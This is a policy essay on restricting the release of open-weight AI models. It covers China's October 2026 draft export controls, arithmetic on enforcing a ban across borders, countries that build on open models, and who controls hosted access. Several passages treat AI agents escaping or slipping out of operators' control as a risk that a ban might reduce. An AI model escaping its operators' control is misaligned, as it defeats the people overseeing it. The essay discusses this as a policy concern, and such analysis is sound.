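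The success of any ban depends more on China, because most of the capable open-weight models come from there. President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" at a conference in July. Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) thinks the Chinese government wants both equally and has not decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang describe growing support among Chinese legal scholars for tiered controls. One of these scholars, Chen Bing, would require only a filing for basic open models but a security assessment for leading ones, and would in principle prohibit the open release of models that affect national security.

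On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export "important" large models under restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants, among other things, to prevent misuse of systems that autonomously write and modify malicious software.

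The draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, so it treats hosted access much more leniently than the US did in June. It also excludes technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It concerns transfers abroad rather than the danger a model might pose inside China.

Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the draft had not ended the release of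 leading models. Public comments closed on November 15. If the final rules are stricter, they could limit the supply of powerful open weights more than any American ban.

### Enforcement across borders

One permissive country can undo a ban everywhere else, because a model published there soon reaches the rest of the world. Suppose several developers could publish a model of a given strength, and each has a 90% chance of withholding it under the law of its own country. If their decisions are independent, then

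Chance that nobody publishes = 0.9^(number of developers)

The chance is 81% with two developers, 59% with five, and 12% with 20. Five developers would give roughly the 60% chance assumed in the first section's example.

Supporters of a ban reply that few organizations can train such models, and that governments can track the chips they need. The first point has good evidence behind it. Cheung and Wang report that the founder of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In 2025, the four biggest American technology companies spent $350 billion or more, while their Chinese rivals spent less than $40 billion. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers.

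This advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient. Even at the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in three years. Tracking chips therefore gives governments time to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep that level of ability scarce forever.

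The US and Chinese governments have reasons to cooperate. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for coordination if both sides act in good faith. But in July both countries were among 21 economies that endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to the analysis firm theCUBE Research. That endorsement commits them to much less than a shared limit on publishing weights would.

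Critics also object that a domestic ban restricts mainly the people who obey it. The Next Web makes this argument about both the June order and a possible ban on Chinese models. The objection is strong if the main danger is deliberate attack, since attackers ignore bans, but weaker if the main danger is loss of control, because many careless operators are ordinary businesses that would obey.

Take the earlier example of 100,000 operators who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing control of a model.

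| Who still runs the model | Chance of at least one loss of control in a year |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 operators | 63% |
| 5,000 who ignore a ban and are as careful as the rest | 5% |
| 5,000 who ignore a ban and are ten times as likely to fail | 39% |

Even a ban that some people ignore might therefore prevent many accidents, though how many depends on who ignores it. A ban also gives people who run a forbidden model a reason to hide it, so they may not ask for help when an agent gets out of control. A government could reduce this problem by promising not to prosecute anyone who promptly reports an escape.

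### Countries that rely on open models

A ban would hurt some countries much more than others. The US and China have their own leading developers, while many other countries adapt published models to their languages and public services. Singapore's national AI program has built on Alibaba's Qwen. Six national or regional projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, have built on models from the French company Mistral, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post on the newsletter Consensus Drift.

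Besides low prices, these countries want open weights because a government with its own copy can run the model offline on confidential data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. RUSI argues that the June order showed how quickly the US government can end allied users' access to hosted models. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries toward using open models and building their own.

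However, open weights give only partial independence. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, by the think tank CFG, warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a commercial version of the same problem, in which Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products around them.

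The supply of new open models may also shrink without an American ban. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) interprets China's October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Developers can change their policies too, and Meta has judged one of its models unsuitable for open release in its current form.

Countries that depend on published models would keep the copies they already have, but those copies would fall behind newer models. If the length of task that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model that matches them today would, in a year, handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the leading models of that time could. This may not matter for translating documents or answering questions about taxes, but it matters much more for cyber defense, where an old model might face attacks from a new one.

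A ban limited to the most autonomous models would not affect most national projects. For the rest, governments that ask others to give up downloads could offer hosted access in return, through several providers in different countries and under a treaty that limits when anyone may cut it off. The June order makes such promises harder to believe. A country that has lost access once will probably want the weights stored on its own territory, under joint supervision, before it agrees to depend on a hosted model.

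### Who decides on access

Under a ban on downloads, whoever controls hosted access decides who can use the most capable models. RUSI distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the security researchers and businesses that use models to fix flaws in their own systems. AI companies have mostly set the terms for each group separately. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

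RUSI accepts that governments may need to see powerful models, but it objects to a threshold that outsiders cannot examine. It contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's, which has a published basis in law. Without common standards, it says, each company negotiates alone with a government that may also be an important customer. A company could then shape its product to please officials, or officials could favor a company that cooperates.

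Secrecy would especially weaken a ban on publishing weights, because a foreign government cannot copy a threshold it has never seen and a small developer cannot tell whether its next model will cross it. A ban that other countries are supposed to join therefore needs a public threshold, an independent body that applies it, and a way for developers to appeal before anyone publishes the weights. There may still be good reasons to classify some details of a hacking or weapons test.
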